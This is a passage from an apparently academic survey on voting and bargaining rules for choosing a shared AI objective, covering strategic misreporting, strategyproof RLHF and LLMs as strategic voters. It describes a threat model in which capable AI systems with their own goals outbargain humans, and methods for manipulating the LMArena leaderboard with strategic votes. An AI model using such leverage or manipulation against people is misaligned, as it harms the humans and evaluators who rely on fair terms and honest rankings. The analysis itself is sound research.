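| 0 | W, X, Y, Z | Y | Y |
| 50 | W, Y, Z | Y | Z |
| 62 | W, Z | W | Z |
| 66 | Z | Z | Z |

At 50, stakeholder 3 has a good reason to stay, and the others can keep it without moving from Y to Z. The licence threat has no effect either. It lowers stakeholder 1's fallback without raising stakeholder 3's, so all four objectives remain and Y still wins. Stakeholder 3 could refuse to sign in the hope of getting Z, but the rule would still choose Y.

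The method's weakness appears when stakeholder 3's minimum is 62. Y gives stakeholder 3 only 60, so the rule switches to W, which gives it 5 more when it needed only 2 and takes 40 from stakeholder 1. If the parties could use lotteries, about a 94% chance of Y and a 6% chance of Z would give stakeholder 3 an expected 62 and leave stakeholder 1 with about 57. A small side payment, which stakeholder 1 would gladly make, could also meet stakeholder 3's minimum. A consortium with only a few options should look for such a payment before applying the minimum mechanically.

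Agreement can also become impossible when several parties have strong outside options. If stakeholder 1 could get 61 alone and stakeholder 3 could get 41, no objective on the list would keep both. The consortium may have to meet a party's minimum to keep that party, but this doesn't mean the party deserves it, because an option obtained through theft can be just as effective a reason to leave as one obtained through work.

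### When the weaker party's fallback gets worse

A minimum based on outside options protects a party only as well as those options do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this to bargaining between humans and AI systems that may have goals of their own. It examines the hope that the two will keep needing each other, so that both stay better off together.

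Mohseni points out that bargaining theory does not tie the disagreement point to what a party had before the parties met. Each party is guaranteed only what it would get if cooperation stopped at the time of bargaining. By then, AI may have outbid people for land, energy and materials. An agreement could be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave humans worse off than if there had been no AI.

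In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without humans, so an AI that doesn't care about them will give them at most the share 1 − θ. If AI has made the resources humans hold four times as productive, a quarter share is enough to restore their payoff from before AI. Provided that a quarter also sustains human labour and institutions, both sides can gain from exchange only while the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without humans, however large total output is.

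Even if the AI depends completely on humans, they aren't guaranteed a good deal. If the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power, it has to give humans only enough to keep them working, which may be less than they had before. Some people also have more leverage than others. If the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, can do well for much longer than everyone else.

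Humans can also have leverage because they can do damage. Suppose they could do 30 units of damage to an AI that no longer needs them. If the AI produces 100 units, they can threaten 30% of its output, which is more than the quarter they need. If its output grows to 300, the same damage is only 10%, which is less than they need. Once humans have lost both kinds of leverage, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them enough to give up resources.

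These results depend on Mohseni's assumption that AI's independence and bargaining power will grow with its capability. Mohseni accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking human resources could leave people no worse off. If AI's independence and bargaining power do grow, one conclusion is that people should make binding agreements while they still have leverage, since a stronger AI would have less reason to offer good terms.

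The same thing can happen between human stakeholders. Suppose stakeholder 2 used to get 65 from a business that the others' AI systems have since destroyed, leaving it with an outside option of 0. If the minimum is based on current options, Y still wins. If the consortium guarantees stakeholder 2 its former 65, only W qualifies. Mohseni uses the situation before AI to test the hope of mutual benefit and doesn't claim that it is the right standard of fairness. That standard would protect the profits of a former monopoly as much as a destroyed livelihood.

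### Agreeing on standards instead of dividing influence

Some researchers would rather not combine preferences into a single objective. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. A triage model, for example, would follow different standards from a writing assistant. The researchers call this approach contractualist and expect it to produce many AI systems, each with its own agreed norms, rather than one powerful system aligned with humanity's combined preferences.

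They believe that preferences are a poor foundation because people construct them from reasons and values, and because some preferences are antisocial. Combining preferences discards the reasons. A hospital may want Z because it would save lives, and a company because it would cost less, yet both could report the same utility. If the stakeholders discuss what a triage model should do for patients, the hospital's reason is relevant, but stakeholder 3's ability to build its own model is not.

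The role of outside options depends on what "negotiated" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contractarians such as Gauthier, who model the social contract as a bargain between parties with partly conflicting interests, from contractualists such as Rawls and Thomas Scanlon. Contractualists restrict how the terms are chosen so that the choice is free of bias, and in principle one person could make it. If a laboratory can walk out whenever it dislikes a proposed norm, the negotiation is a contractarian bargain, even if its organisers describe it differently. To keep bargaining power from affecting the outcome, the organisers would need rules about which reasons count and someone to apply those rules.

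Having many systems would reduce conflicts and make leaving easier, since the three organisations could each run their own model for internal work. They would still have to agree wherever one system affects everybody, for instance on which dangerous requests every model should refuse. A party that can ignore the agreement would again have an advantage.

### Votes that a strong party can refuse

Voting rules don't take outside options into account, so W wins the consortium's majority vote whether stakeholder 3 could get 0 or 50 alone. But the parties also have to accept the result, and their outside options can affect whether they do.

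If stakeholder 1 could get 30 by leaving, it would refuse both W and Z. That leaves X and Y, and Y wins a vote between them. If stakeholder 1 could get more than 60 by leaving, it would accept only X, which both other stakeholders rank last. A vote restricted to objectives that everybody would accept can therefore favor a stakeholder with a good outside option as much as bargaining does.

How far the others should give way depends on how much they need that party. Under Y, stakeholders 2 and 3 each get 60. If W would still be worth more than 60 to each of them without stakeholder 1, they could adopt W and let stakeholder 1 leave, so its good outside option would bring it little influence. But if stakeholder 1 supplies most of the chips and W would be worth only 40 to each of them without it, they would do better to accept Y.

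National elections limit this kind of pressure because the losers usually can't leave with their share of the country, and courts can enforce the result. A consortium would have to create similar conditions, for example by having its members transfer chips, data and licences to a jointly owned body before the first vote, on terms that prevent them from taking these back if they lose. The members with the best outside options have the least reason to agree, so the consortium would probably have to secure the transfer before any member knows it could succeed alone.

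## Misreporting preferences to a voting rule

A stakeholder that accepts the result of a vote can still try to change it by submitting a false ballot. In the consortium, stakeholder 1's true ranking is X, Y, W, Z. W wins under the Borda count, which gives stakeholder 1 a utility of only 20. Suppose stakeholder 1 reports Y, X, Z, W instead.

| Objective | Points with an honest ballot | Points with the false ballot |
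|---|---:|---:|
| W | 6 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 6 |
| Z | 4 | 5 |

Y now wins and stakeholder 1 gets 60. The false ballot moves Y above X, which had no chance of winning, and drops W, Y's main rival, to last place. Either change alone would produce only a tie.

The lie arguably improves the result, since Y has a larger sum of utilities and a higher minimum than W. But a stakeholder that barely minded W could get the same result by submitting the same false ballot.

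The other stakeholders can misreport too. If stakeholder 3 expects stakeholder 1's false ballot, it can rank the objectives W, Z, X, Y, and W wins again by 6 points to 5. But suppose stakeholder 2 instead tries to protect W by reporting that same ranking while stakeholder 1 submits its false ballot. Z then wins with 6 points. Stakeholder 1 gets 15, its worst possible outcome, and stakeholder 2 gets 58 rather than the 60 it would have got by voting honestly.

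### Why almost every voting rule has this problem

A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about rules that accept any rankings, pick one winner without using chance and allow at least three different options to win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. Under any other such rule, somebody can gain by lying for at least one set of preferences, though the theorem doesn't show how often this happens.

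If every ballot but one is fixed, the options that the remaining voter could still bring about form a menu. Building on work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, Wojtowicz and colleagues define a voting rule as strategyproof if the voter can't change this menu and an honest ballot always gets the voter their favorite option on it.

Suppose there are two voters and three options, and the second voter ranks them A, B, C. The first voter's menu must include A, because a strategyproof rule that lets every option win has to pick an option that both voters rank first. Could the menu be just A and B? Consider what happens if the second voter reports A, C, B instead:

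- If B drops off the menu, a first voter who ranks B, A, C gets A instead of B. The second voter would therefore gain by making this false report.
- If B stays and C joins it, a first voter who ranks C, A, B gets C instead of A. A second voter whose true ranking is A, C, B would gain by reporting A, B, C.
- If the menu stays the same, a first voter who ranks C, B, A gets B. A second voter whose true ranking is A, C, B would rather have C, and could get it by ranking C first.

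Somebody gains by lying in every case, so the menu can't be only A and B. It can't be only A and C either. If it were, a first voter who ranks B, C, A would get C, and the second voter could get B instead by ranking it first. So the menu must contain either all three options, in which case the first voter decides, or only A, in which case the second voter decides. Further steps show that the same voter always decides, and extend the result to more voters and options.

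Gibbard extended the theorem in 1977 to rules that use chance. If a voter swaps two neighbouring options on its ballot, a strategyproof rule may shift probability only between those two options, towards the one that moved up. Borda violates this condition. When stakeholder 1 swaps W and Z on its honest ballot, W, Y and Z tie, so Y gains a chance of winning even though the swap didn't involve it.

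Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either uses only one voter's ballot or chooses between two options fixed in advance. If the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another, it must be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator. These results apply to rules that ask voters for rankings. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that fully characterizing the strategyproof rules that ask for utilities and may use lotteries is a long-standing open problem.

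### What honest voting costs

Under a random dictatorship, a voter's ballot affects the outcome only when that voter is chosen to decide alone, so nobody has a reason to lie. If the consortium could use one, the expected sum of utilities would be about 169, compared with 185 for X and 180 for Y.

The consortium could instead draw two objectives at random and hold a majority vote between them. With only two options, voting for the one you like less can't help you. W would then win half the time, Y a third and Z a sixth, for an expected sum of about 166. But the draw might produce two bad options and leave out one that everybody prefers.

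Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match a random dictatorship's average effect on everyone, so a chatbot's developer wouldn't have to draw a new dictator for each conversation. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the responses. Ordinary RLHF approaches the same result in a limiting case where choices contain no randomness and each person's share of the labels is the same for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the developer can hold a separate majority vote on each question the model will face, if each is a choice between two responses. This is strategyproof because, in their setup, a vote on one question has no effect on the others.

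Choosing the median also removes the incentive to misreport when preferences have a single peak, meaning that each voter likes options less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction along a shared scale. Suppose five people want a chatbot's caution set at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median is 5. The person who wants 8 can't raise it by reporting 10, and could only lower it by reporting less than 5. If the developer used the average instead, reporting 10 would raise the setting from 5.4 to 5.8.

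The consortium's preferences happen to be single-peaked when the objectives are ordered X, Y, W, Z. The three favourites are X, W and Z, so the median is W. Stakeholder 1 can't get Y by lying, because the median stays at W unless it reports Z, which it likes even less. But W gives it only 20, and under the median rule it can't honestly report how strongly it objects.

The median is also safe from misreporting only if each stakeholder reports only a favourite, or a ranking that fits the agreed order. If the consortium accepted any ranking and compared objectives by majority, stakeholder 1 could report the ranking X, Y, Z, W. Majorities would then prefer W to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, and the method of breaking this cycle might pick Y.

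### Labellers who want to steer a model

A reward model fitted to labellers' pooled comparisons ranks responses in much the same way as a Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers try to steer the trained model towards their own preferences.

In their model, k labellers each compare n pairs of responses chosen by the developer. Each labeller's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as how detailed or how cautious it is. The developer knows the features but has to learn the weights. An honest labeller chooses according to their true weights, with some randomness, while a strategic labeller chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise the average reward across labellers. A training method is strategyproof if honest labelling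 is at least as good for each labeller as strategic labelling, whatever data the others supply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved with small examples that two existing methods fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the sum of the learned rewards while allowing for uncertainty about them. Its example has two responses, A and B, and enough data to learn every weight exactly.

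| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labeller 1's true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2's true reward | 0.50 | 0 |
| Labeller 1's false reward | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, A has the larger sum, 1.00 against B's 0.75. Labeller 1 then pretends to dislike a feature that labeller 2 values, though labeller 1 is indifferent to it. This lowers A's sum to 0.50, so the method picks B and labeller 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.50. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to raise the reward of the worst-off labeller.

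A single strategic labeller can do far more damage. Suppose four labellers each value response A at 25 and B at nothing, while a fifth values B at 1 and A at nothing. B also has a feature that nobody cares about. The fifth labeller can pretend to value that feature by choosing responses that have it so consistently that the method infers a reward of just over 100 for B. B then wins, and the labellers' total true welfare falls from 100 to 1. The general proof has the same structure and shows that Pessimistic Social Welfare can lose nearly all the welfare available.

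The trick depends on one labeller being able to express a preference as strong as the other four labellers' combined. Rescaling everybody's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would defeat it here, because A would win by 4 to 1. But any such repair that made a method fully strategyproof would greatly reduce welfare in some cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data.

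The proof turns an election into a labelling problem, with candidates as responses and voters as labellers. Each labeller gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, almost 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest. If the training method is strategyproof, the corresponding voting rule must be too, so Gibbard's and Satterthwaite's results apply to that rule.

With five labellers, the ceiling is 20% of the best possible total. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and all five share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of 4.95. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, which gives a total of 1, or about 20% of the best result. Rules that choose between two fixed responses don't solve this, because when there are many possible responses, the two will usually not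 include the shared second choice.

This limits what a method can guarantee but doesn't predict how it will usually perform. In the consortium, a random dictatorship would reach about 92% of the largest sum. Random dictatorship does badly when nobody's favourite suits anyone else but everyone would happily accept the same alternative, which is when compromise is most useful for a shared AI.

### Taking the median of what labellers want

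Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed an algorithm that avoids the worst of this trade-off under extra assumptions. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those comparisons.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across labellers, for every combination of plausible weights.
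4. Choose the policy whose welfare is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The main assumption is that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. The algorithm then amounts to a separate vote on each feature. If the median weight is positive, the model provides as much of the feature as possible, and if it is negative, as little as possible. A labeller who wants more of a feature can't benefit from reporting that they want less, so honest reporting is their best strategy when the developer can observe the weights exactly.

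In practice the developer has to estimate them, and errors leave a little room for manipulation. With high probability, labeller i's gain from lying is at most

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and κ_i is smaller when the labeller's comparisons cover more of what the model might do. Four times as many comparisons from each labeller would roughly halve this limit. Good coverage has to extend well beyond the best policy, because a false report might push the model almost anywhere.

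The welfare lost compared with the best policy also has an upper bound with two terms. One shrinks as more labellers take part. The other is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each of them supplies. If the developer doubles the number of labellers, each has to supply about four times as many comparisons to keep this term from growing, which makes about eight times as many in total.

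The first term relies on the median of the labellers' weights approaching their average as more labellers join. This fails when opinions are skewed. Suppose six labellers in ten gain 1 from a feature and the other four lose 2. The median is 1 but the average is −0.2, so the algorithm would provide as much of the feature as possible even though the feature does more harm than good. Adding more labellers with the same split of opinions would not change the median or the average.

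The independence assumption is also strong. For example, a reply to a dangerous request can hardly become both more detailed and more cautious. When features conflict like this, labellers may have reason to give up some of one to gain more of another, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives that group's favourite response. Under its method, a group does best to name its true favourite, but it may gain a limited amount by lying about the rest of its ranking. Other researchers train a rule to keep the gain from lying small. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that this can make a rule seem safer than it is. In learned auctions, developers search for the most profitable lie during training, and a weak search can miss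 lies that would later succeed.

### When AI agents cast the votes

Learned agents voted strategically before researchers began testing language models as voters. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) treated moral theories as voters that jointly control one agent. Each theory had a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against the agent's actions. The method weighted each theory's votes by the designer's confidence in that theory and chose the action with the largest total. Ecoffet and Lehman called this Nash voting because they trained the theories' voting policies toward a Nash equilibrium.

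One test was a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for N people.

| Theory | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −N |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When N is large, diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise, since it is close to the best outcome for both theories. Apart from minor artefacts, the trained agent never chose it. Each theory did best by putting its whole budget on its favourite action, so the agent took the favourite action of whichever theory the designer had more confidence in.

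In another version, the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced. The agent then sometimes diverted the trolley, so part of the problem had come from training each theory against a known opponent.

Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy was variance voting, which takes away the theories' control over their votes. It calculates each theory's votes directly from its values, rescaled so that all theories' values vary by the same amount, and it readily produced the compromise. A designer can do this for a moral theory because the designer wrote down its values, but human stakeholders have to be asked for theirs and can lie. The outcome of variance voting also depended on options that neither theory favored. Adding a "doomsday" action that both theories rejected made the agent choose to do nothing more often, because more of utilitarianism's influence went to opposing the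 new option.

Language models might also misreport preferences if companies let the models vote for them. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 600 small elections. Before voting, a model is told its own true preferences, the other four voters' ballots and the voting rule. The elections have three to five options and use plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff or a count of majority contests won. Depending on the version, the instructions ask the model to vote sincerely, win by any valid ballot, remember the value of honest voting or act as an expert in voting theory. A program checks every possible ballot to find out whether a dishonest one would get the model a result it prefers.

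Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report no results for language models on this test, and they found no peer-reviewed study that had measured the same thing. They do give baselines for the 300 elections where a voter could gain by lying. A random ballot improved the outcome in 22% of cases, with rates of 13% under Borda and 30% under instant runoff.

Tests on other strategic tasks suggest that the answer will depend on the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put two models in an auction where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. Llama 4 Scout did this in all 30 runs, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did it only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Both are much weaker than the best models of 2026. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that people in laboratory experiments also sometimes misreport when honesty is their best strategy.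 Voters may therefore misreport even under a strategyproof rule, because they may not notice that lying can't help them.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in 39,569 exchanges as advisers whose interests differed from those of the person they advised. Without prompting, the models stated the truth plus a fixed bias, which the recipient could easily correct, rather than giving the deliberately vague advice that standard theory predicts. When the researchers told them how many vague categories the theory predicts, the strongest reasoning model worked out the exact categories and used them in 84% to 99% of its messages, while models without extended reasoning never did.

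But vagueness usually left the adviser worse off in this game, so the models may have had no reason to be strategic. In a vote, by contrast, a false ballot can get the voter a better outcome, and a model told to get the best result for its company might well look for one that would help.

### Manipulating real preference data

The clearest evidence from real preference data concerns leaderboards. On LMArena, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site combines their votes with the Bradley–Terry model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated adding up to 10,000 strategic votes to about 100,000 real comparisons of 55 models.

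Their most effective strategy raised some models by up to 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than 10. A strategy requiring far fewer resources raised models by up to 15 places. In this strategy, the attacker votes for the favoured model whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models shown. Votes between other models matter because a Borda score depends on how rivals do against everyone else, which is also why stakeholder 1 could help Y by dropping W.

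Attackers first have to work out which models wrote the anonymous answers. Fleisig and colleagues could do this with over 80% precision for models with public weights. They were less accurate for models available only through a company's servers, but still did better than chance.

They also found that an attacker can raise a model's rank without casting false votes, by choosing questions that suit the model and then judging the answers honestly. Extra comparisons in Hungarian, for instance, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. A strategyproof rule wouldn't prevent this, because every vote is sincere.

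Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move the live rankings, so their results show only what an attacker could do. An attacker would also need many votes. In the dataset of 100,000 votes, about 2,000 strategic votes could move many models up two or three places. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so manipulating LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes, would take about 100,000 strategic votes.

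According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, voters in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections, have voted strategically and nominated extra candidates to help their favourites. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, where a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on. Nauru's points wouldn't protect the consortium, though, because stakeholder 1's false ballot would still make Y the winner, with 1.83 points to W's 1.75.

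### How much a liar needs to know

Stakeholder 1 gains from lying because it knows how the others will vote. Suppose instead that it is sure of stakeholder 2's ballot but thinks stakeholder 3 might rank the objectives X, Z, Y, W. If stakeholder 3 does so, an honest ballot would make X win and give stakeholder 1 its full 100, while the false ballot would make Y win and give it 40 less. If stakeholder 3 votes as in the original example, the false ballot gives stakeholder 1 40 more than an honest one. Lying is therefore worthwhile only if stakeholder 1 thinks the original vote is more likely than not.

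Under Borda, a stakeholder with no information about the others' ballots does best by ranking the objectives in its true order of preference. If stakeholder 1 thinks every possible pair of ballots from the others is equally likely, an objective's chance of winning depends only on where stakeholder 1 ranks it, and a higher place gives a better chance.

Parties usually know something, but not everything, about how others will vote. Wesley Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with different amounts of information, in experiments that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise. The networks learned to manipulate Borda fairly easily but had difficulty with instant runoff. Some lies need very little information. When a rule adds up reported scores and only two options can win, a party can never hurt itself by exaggerating the difference between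 them.

The risk is therefore greatest in a small consortium, whose members will probably have learned one another's preferences while arguing for months about the objective. A labeller who is one of thousands, never sees anyone else's choices and doesn't know how the developer will combine them has much less information about which misreport would help. A company that controls many labelling accounts can manipulate the result more easily than a single labeller can, especially if the developer publishes running results.

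The consortium could collect sealed ballots and open them all at once so that late voters couldn't react to early ones. Members would still know what they had learned from their discussions. Sealing the ballots would also help less if the consortium published them and later voted on an objective for the next version of its AI, because every member would have a good idea of how the others would vote.

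## Misreporting preferences and outside options in bargaining

A ballot records only a ranking, but a bargaining rule also uses each party's strength of preference and outside option, and a list of the outcomes everyone could accept. A party can lie about any of these.

### Hiding caution

Suppose two parties divide one unit of computing time and get nothing if they can't agree. One has linear utility and values a share s at s, while the other is cautious and values it at √s. If both report honestly, the cautious party gets 1/3 under the Nash solution and about 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, as in the tariff negotiation. If it claims to have linear utility too, both rules give it 1/2 because the parties look identical. The lie is hard to detect because both utility functions rank the shares in the same order, so only the party's choices between lotteries could reveal it.

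Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied what happens when both parties can lie about their preferences. According to the summary in Kıbrıs (2002), *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, each party does best under the Nash solution by claiming as little risk aversion as its preferences allow, whatever the other party claims. With a single good, both claim linear utility and split the good equally, which the developer could have arranged without asking about their preferences.

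This depends on a rule against claiming to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why a party that lies would stop at claiming linear utility. In his version the parties can claim any attitude to risk, but if their claims produce a feasible set that isn't convex, a coin toss decides which of them gets everything. This version has many equilibria, and with the two parties above, the cautious one could end up with any share from 1/4 to 1/2. The other party can get 3/4 by committing first to the claim that a share t is worth 1 − √(1 − t) to it. The cautious party can then accept 1/4 or force the coin toss, and both give it a utility of 1/2.

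An honest party has some protection here. Gómez uses Sobel's finding that when the reports produce a convex feasible set, the Nash solution gives each of two parties at least half of its largest possible utility, according to its own report. The cautious party therefore gets at least a quarter of the unit.

Without lotteries, that protection can disappear. Zhang and Zhang (2014), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, give an example in which one party values a share s at s² and the other party's utility is linear. Under Nash, the first party gets 2/3 if it reports truthfully and 9/10 if it claims to value s at s⁹. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, prove that at least one party can manipulate any two-party method that always moves from a status quo to an efficient outcome. Under Nash, a party that knows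 the other's preferences can lie to get as close as it likes to the best outcome for itself that the other would still accept.

### Lying about several goods

When the parties divide several goods, they can also lie about which ones they want. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) compares the results with an imaginary market in which both parties have equal budgets and prices adjust until everything sells. Sobel proved, for a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, that any allocation this market would produce from the parties' true preferences can also arise when both misreport.

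For example, suppose two laboratories divide one unit of chips and one unit of data. The first would spend two thirds of any budget on chips, and the second two thirds on data. In the market, the two goods cost the same, and each laboratory gets two thirds of the good it prefers and one third of the other. To reach this split by bargaining, both laboratories claim that chips and data are equally valuable to them. Many splits then tie, and the laboratories use the tie-break to select the market split.

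Kıbrıs extends this to public goods, which resemble a shared AI more closely because everyone gets the same amount. Misreporting can again lead to an efficient result, but he gives examples of inefficient equilibria when a party is willing to go without one of the goods.

Lying is more damaging in the consortium, which has four fixed objectives and nothing to divide. Stakeholder 1 truly values Y at 60. If it reports 49, Y's Nash product falls to 176,400, X wins with 180,000, and stakeholder 1 gains 40. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, it would have to report 42 to get the same result. Neither misreport changes its ranking of the objectives.

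Stakeholder 3 can obtain Z in a similar way, by reporting 15 for X, 20 for Y and 25 for W. If both lie, the result depends on who exaggerates more:

| Objective | Stakeholder 1's report | Stakeholder 2's true utility | Stakeholder 3's report | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| W | 2 | 70 | 3 | 420 |
| X | 100 | 45 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Y | 3 | 60 | 2 | 360 |
| Z | 1 | 58 | 95 | 5,510 |

Z wins, which gives stakeholder 1 only 15. If stakeholder 1 had reported 0.5 for Z, X would have won. Both stakeholders are misreporting, and either can always make a more extreme claim. Y, the compromise that honest reports would have produced, comes last.

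### A false outside option

Now suppose that everyone reports their preferences honestly, but only stakeholder 3 knows that it could get 30 alone. If it reports 30, both bargaining rules pick Y. If it claims 50, Nash picks Z, which gives stakeholder 3 an extra 35, and Kalai–Smorodinsky picks W, which gives it an extra 5.

That difference makes Kalai–Smorodinsky look safer, but stakeholder 3 can choose a higher number. The last column of the table shows what happens if the consortium uses the claim only as a minimum and measures the Nash product from zero.

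| Claimed outside option | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Claim used only as a minimum |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 30 | Y | Y | Y |
| 50 | Z | W | Y |
| 56 | Z | Z | Y |
| 62 | Z | Z | W |
| 66 | Z | Z | Z |

Treating the outside option as a minimum therefore doesn't remove the incentive to lie, but stakeholder 3 has to tell a bigger lie, which should be easier to expose.

Bigger lies are also riskier. If stakeholder 3 claims 66, Z is the only objective it appears willing to accept. If stakeholder 1 could secretly get 20 elsewhere, it would refuse Z, and stakeholder 3 would get 30 instead of the 60 it would have got by being honest. The lie is worth telling only if stakeholder 3 thinks the others are more than about 46% likely to accept Z. If stakeholder 1 also lied and claimed 61, no objective would satisfy both claims, even though all three stakeholders would do better under Y than alone.

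The consortium can check some of what a party reports about its outside option. A party gains only by overstating its outside option, so the others can count it as zero until the party proves otherwise. Stakeholder 3 could let an auditor test its smaller model and inspect the running costs. The auditor could confirm that the model works, but not that stakeholder 3 values it at 50, because that figure comes from stakeholder 3's own answers about lotteries.

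### When false preferences change the fallback

A developer could calculate the fallback from the parties' reported preferences instead of asking about their outside options. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) shows that this gives parties another way to cheat, even if they can report only whether they like each item (1) or not (0).

In their example, five people share five items, and each person receives shares that add up to one item. The fallback is an equal share of every item. Persons 1 and 2 like only item 1, persons 3 and 4 like only item 2, and person 5 likes the other three. If everyone reports honestly, the Nash solution gives person 2 half of item 1. If person 2 also claims to like item 2, the calculated value of the fallback to person 2 doubles from 1/5 to 2/5. The Nash solution then gives person 2 11/20 of item 1, plus 1/10 of item 2, which person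 2 doesn't want.

The small gain comes from subtracting the fallback. Aziz and Brown note that maximising the product of utilities without this subtraction is strategyproof for these 0–1 preferences. It is no longer strategyproof once people can report other pairs of values, such as 10 and 1 for one person and 10 and 6 for another.

### False limits on what is possible

Parties can also lie about which outcomes are available. Adding a fifth objective worth 150 to stakeholder 1 moved the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from Y to X but did not change the Nash solution. Stakeholder 1 could get the same result by proposing an objective that nobody knows how to train, as long as the others believe it would work.

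Falsely ruling out an objective can change what both rules pick. If stakeholder 1 says that a contract forbids it to accept Y, both rules pick X. If stakeholder 3 says that its regulator would reject X and Y, only W and Z remain. Nash then picks W, but Kalai–Smorodinsky picks Z, stakeholder 3's favourite. Stakeholder 1's best remaining outcome has fallen from 100 to 20, so the 15 it gets from Z now counts as three quarters of its ideal.

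These claims are easier to check than preferences. The other parties can ask to see the contract or the regulation, and they can pay for a small training run before adding a doubtful objective to the list. If the consortium settles the list before anyone reports utilities, a party will also find it harder to work out which false limit would help it.

### Building a fallback instead of inventing one

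An audit can't solve the problem if stakeholder 3 actually builds a better model. Suppose it spends resources worth 20 to raise its outside option from 30 to 50. The auditor confirms the new figure, and the Nash solution moves to Z. Stakeholder 3 never uses the model but is 15 better off after subtracting the 20 it spent, while the three parties' combined utility falls from 180 to 148.

The other stakeholders can raise their fallbacks too. If stakeholder 1 raises its fallback from 0 to just 2, the Nash solution returns to Y. If stakeholder 3 then raises its fallback to 51, the solution moves back to Z. Stakeholder 1 could end this contest with a fallback above 15, since it would then refuse Z. The consortium would be back where it started, but with two unused models.

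*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies parties who invest in weapons before bargaining. The weapons improve what a party would get if talks failed, but they use up resources that the parties could have shared. When the parties were in symmetric positions, everyone did best under the solution that depended least on the threat point, the equal-sacrifice solution, which makes each party give up the same amount from its best outcome. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can reduce waste even when they sound like rhetoric.

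*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource in the Context of the Classical Liberal Argument for Peace* adds possible gains from trade to this kind of model. If the gains are large enough, the parties don't arm under at least one of the alternative rules, but they always arm to some extent under Nash bargaining. If the gains are small, they arm under every rule considered. A shared AI that offers the consortium's members much more than they could achieve separately may therefore suffer less from this problem, provided they don't use the Nash solution with real fallbacks.

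### The price of honest reports

Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, on the Nobel Prize website (2018), describes the revelation principle, which makes these lies easier to analyse. Any outcome that parties can reach in an equilibrium of some game, even one in which they lie, can also be reached through a procedure under which honesty is an equilibrium. The procedure does for each party what the party would have done by lying. In Crawford and Varian's case, it splits the good equally and ignores what the parties say about risk.

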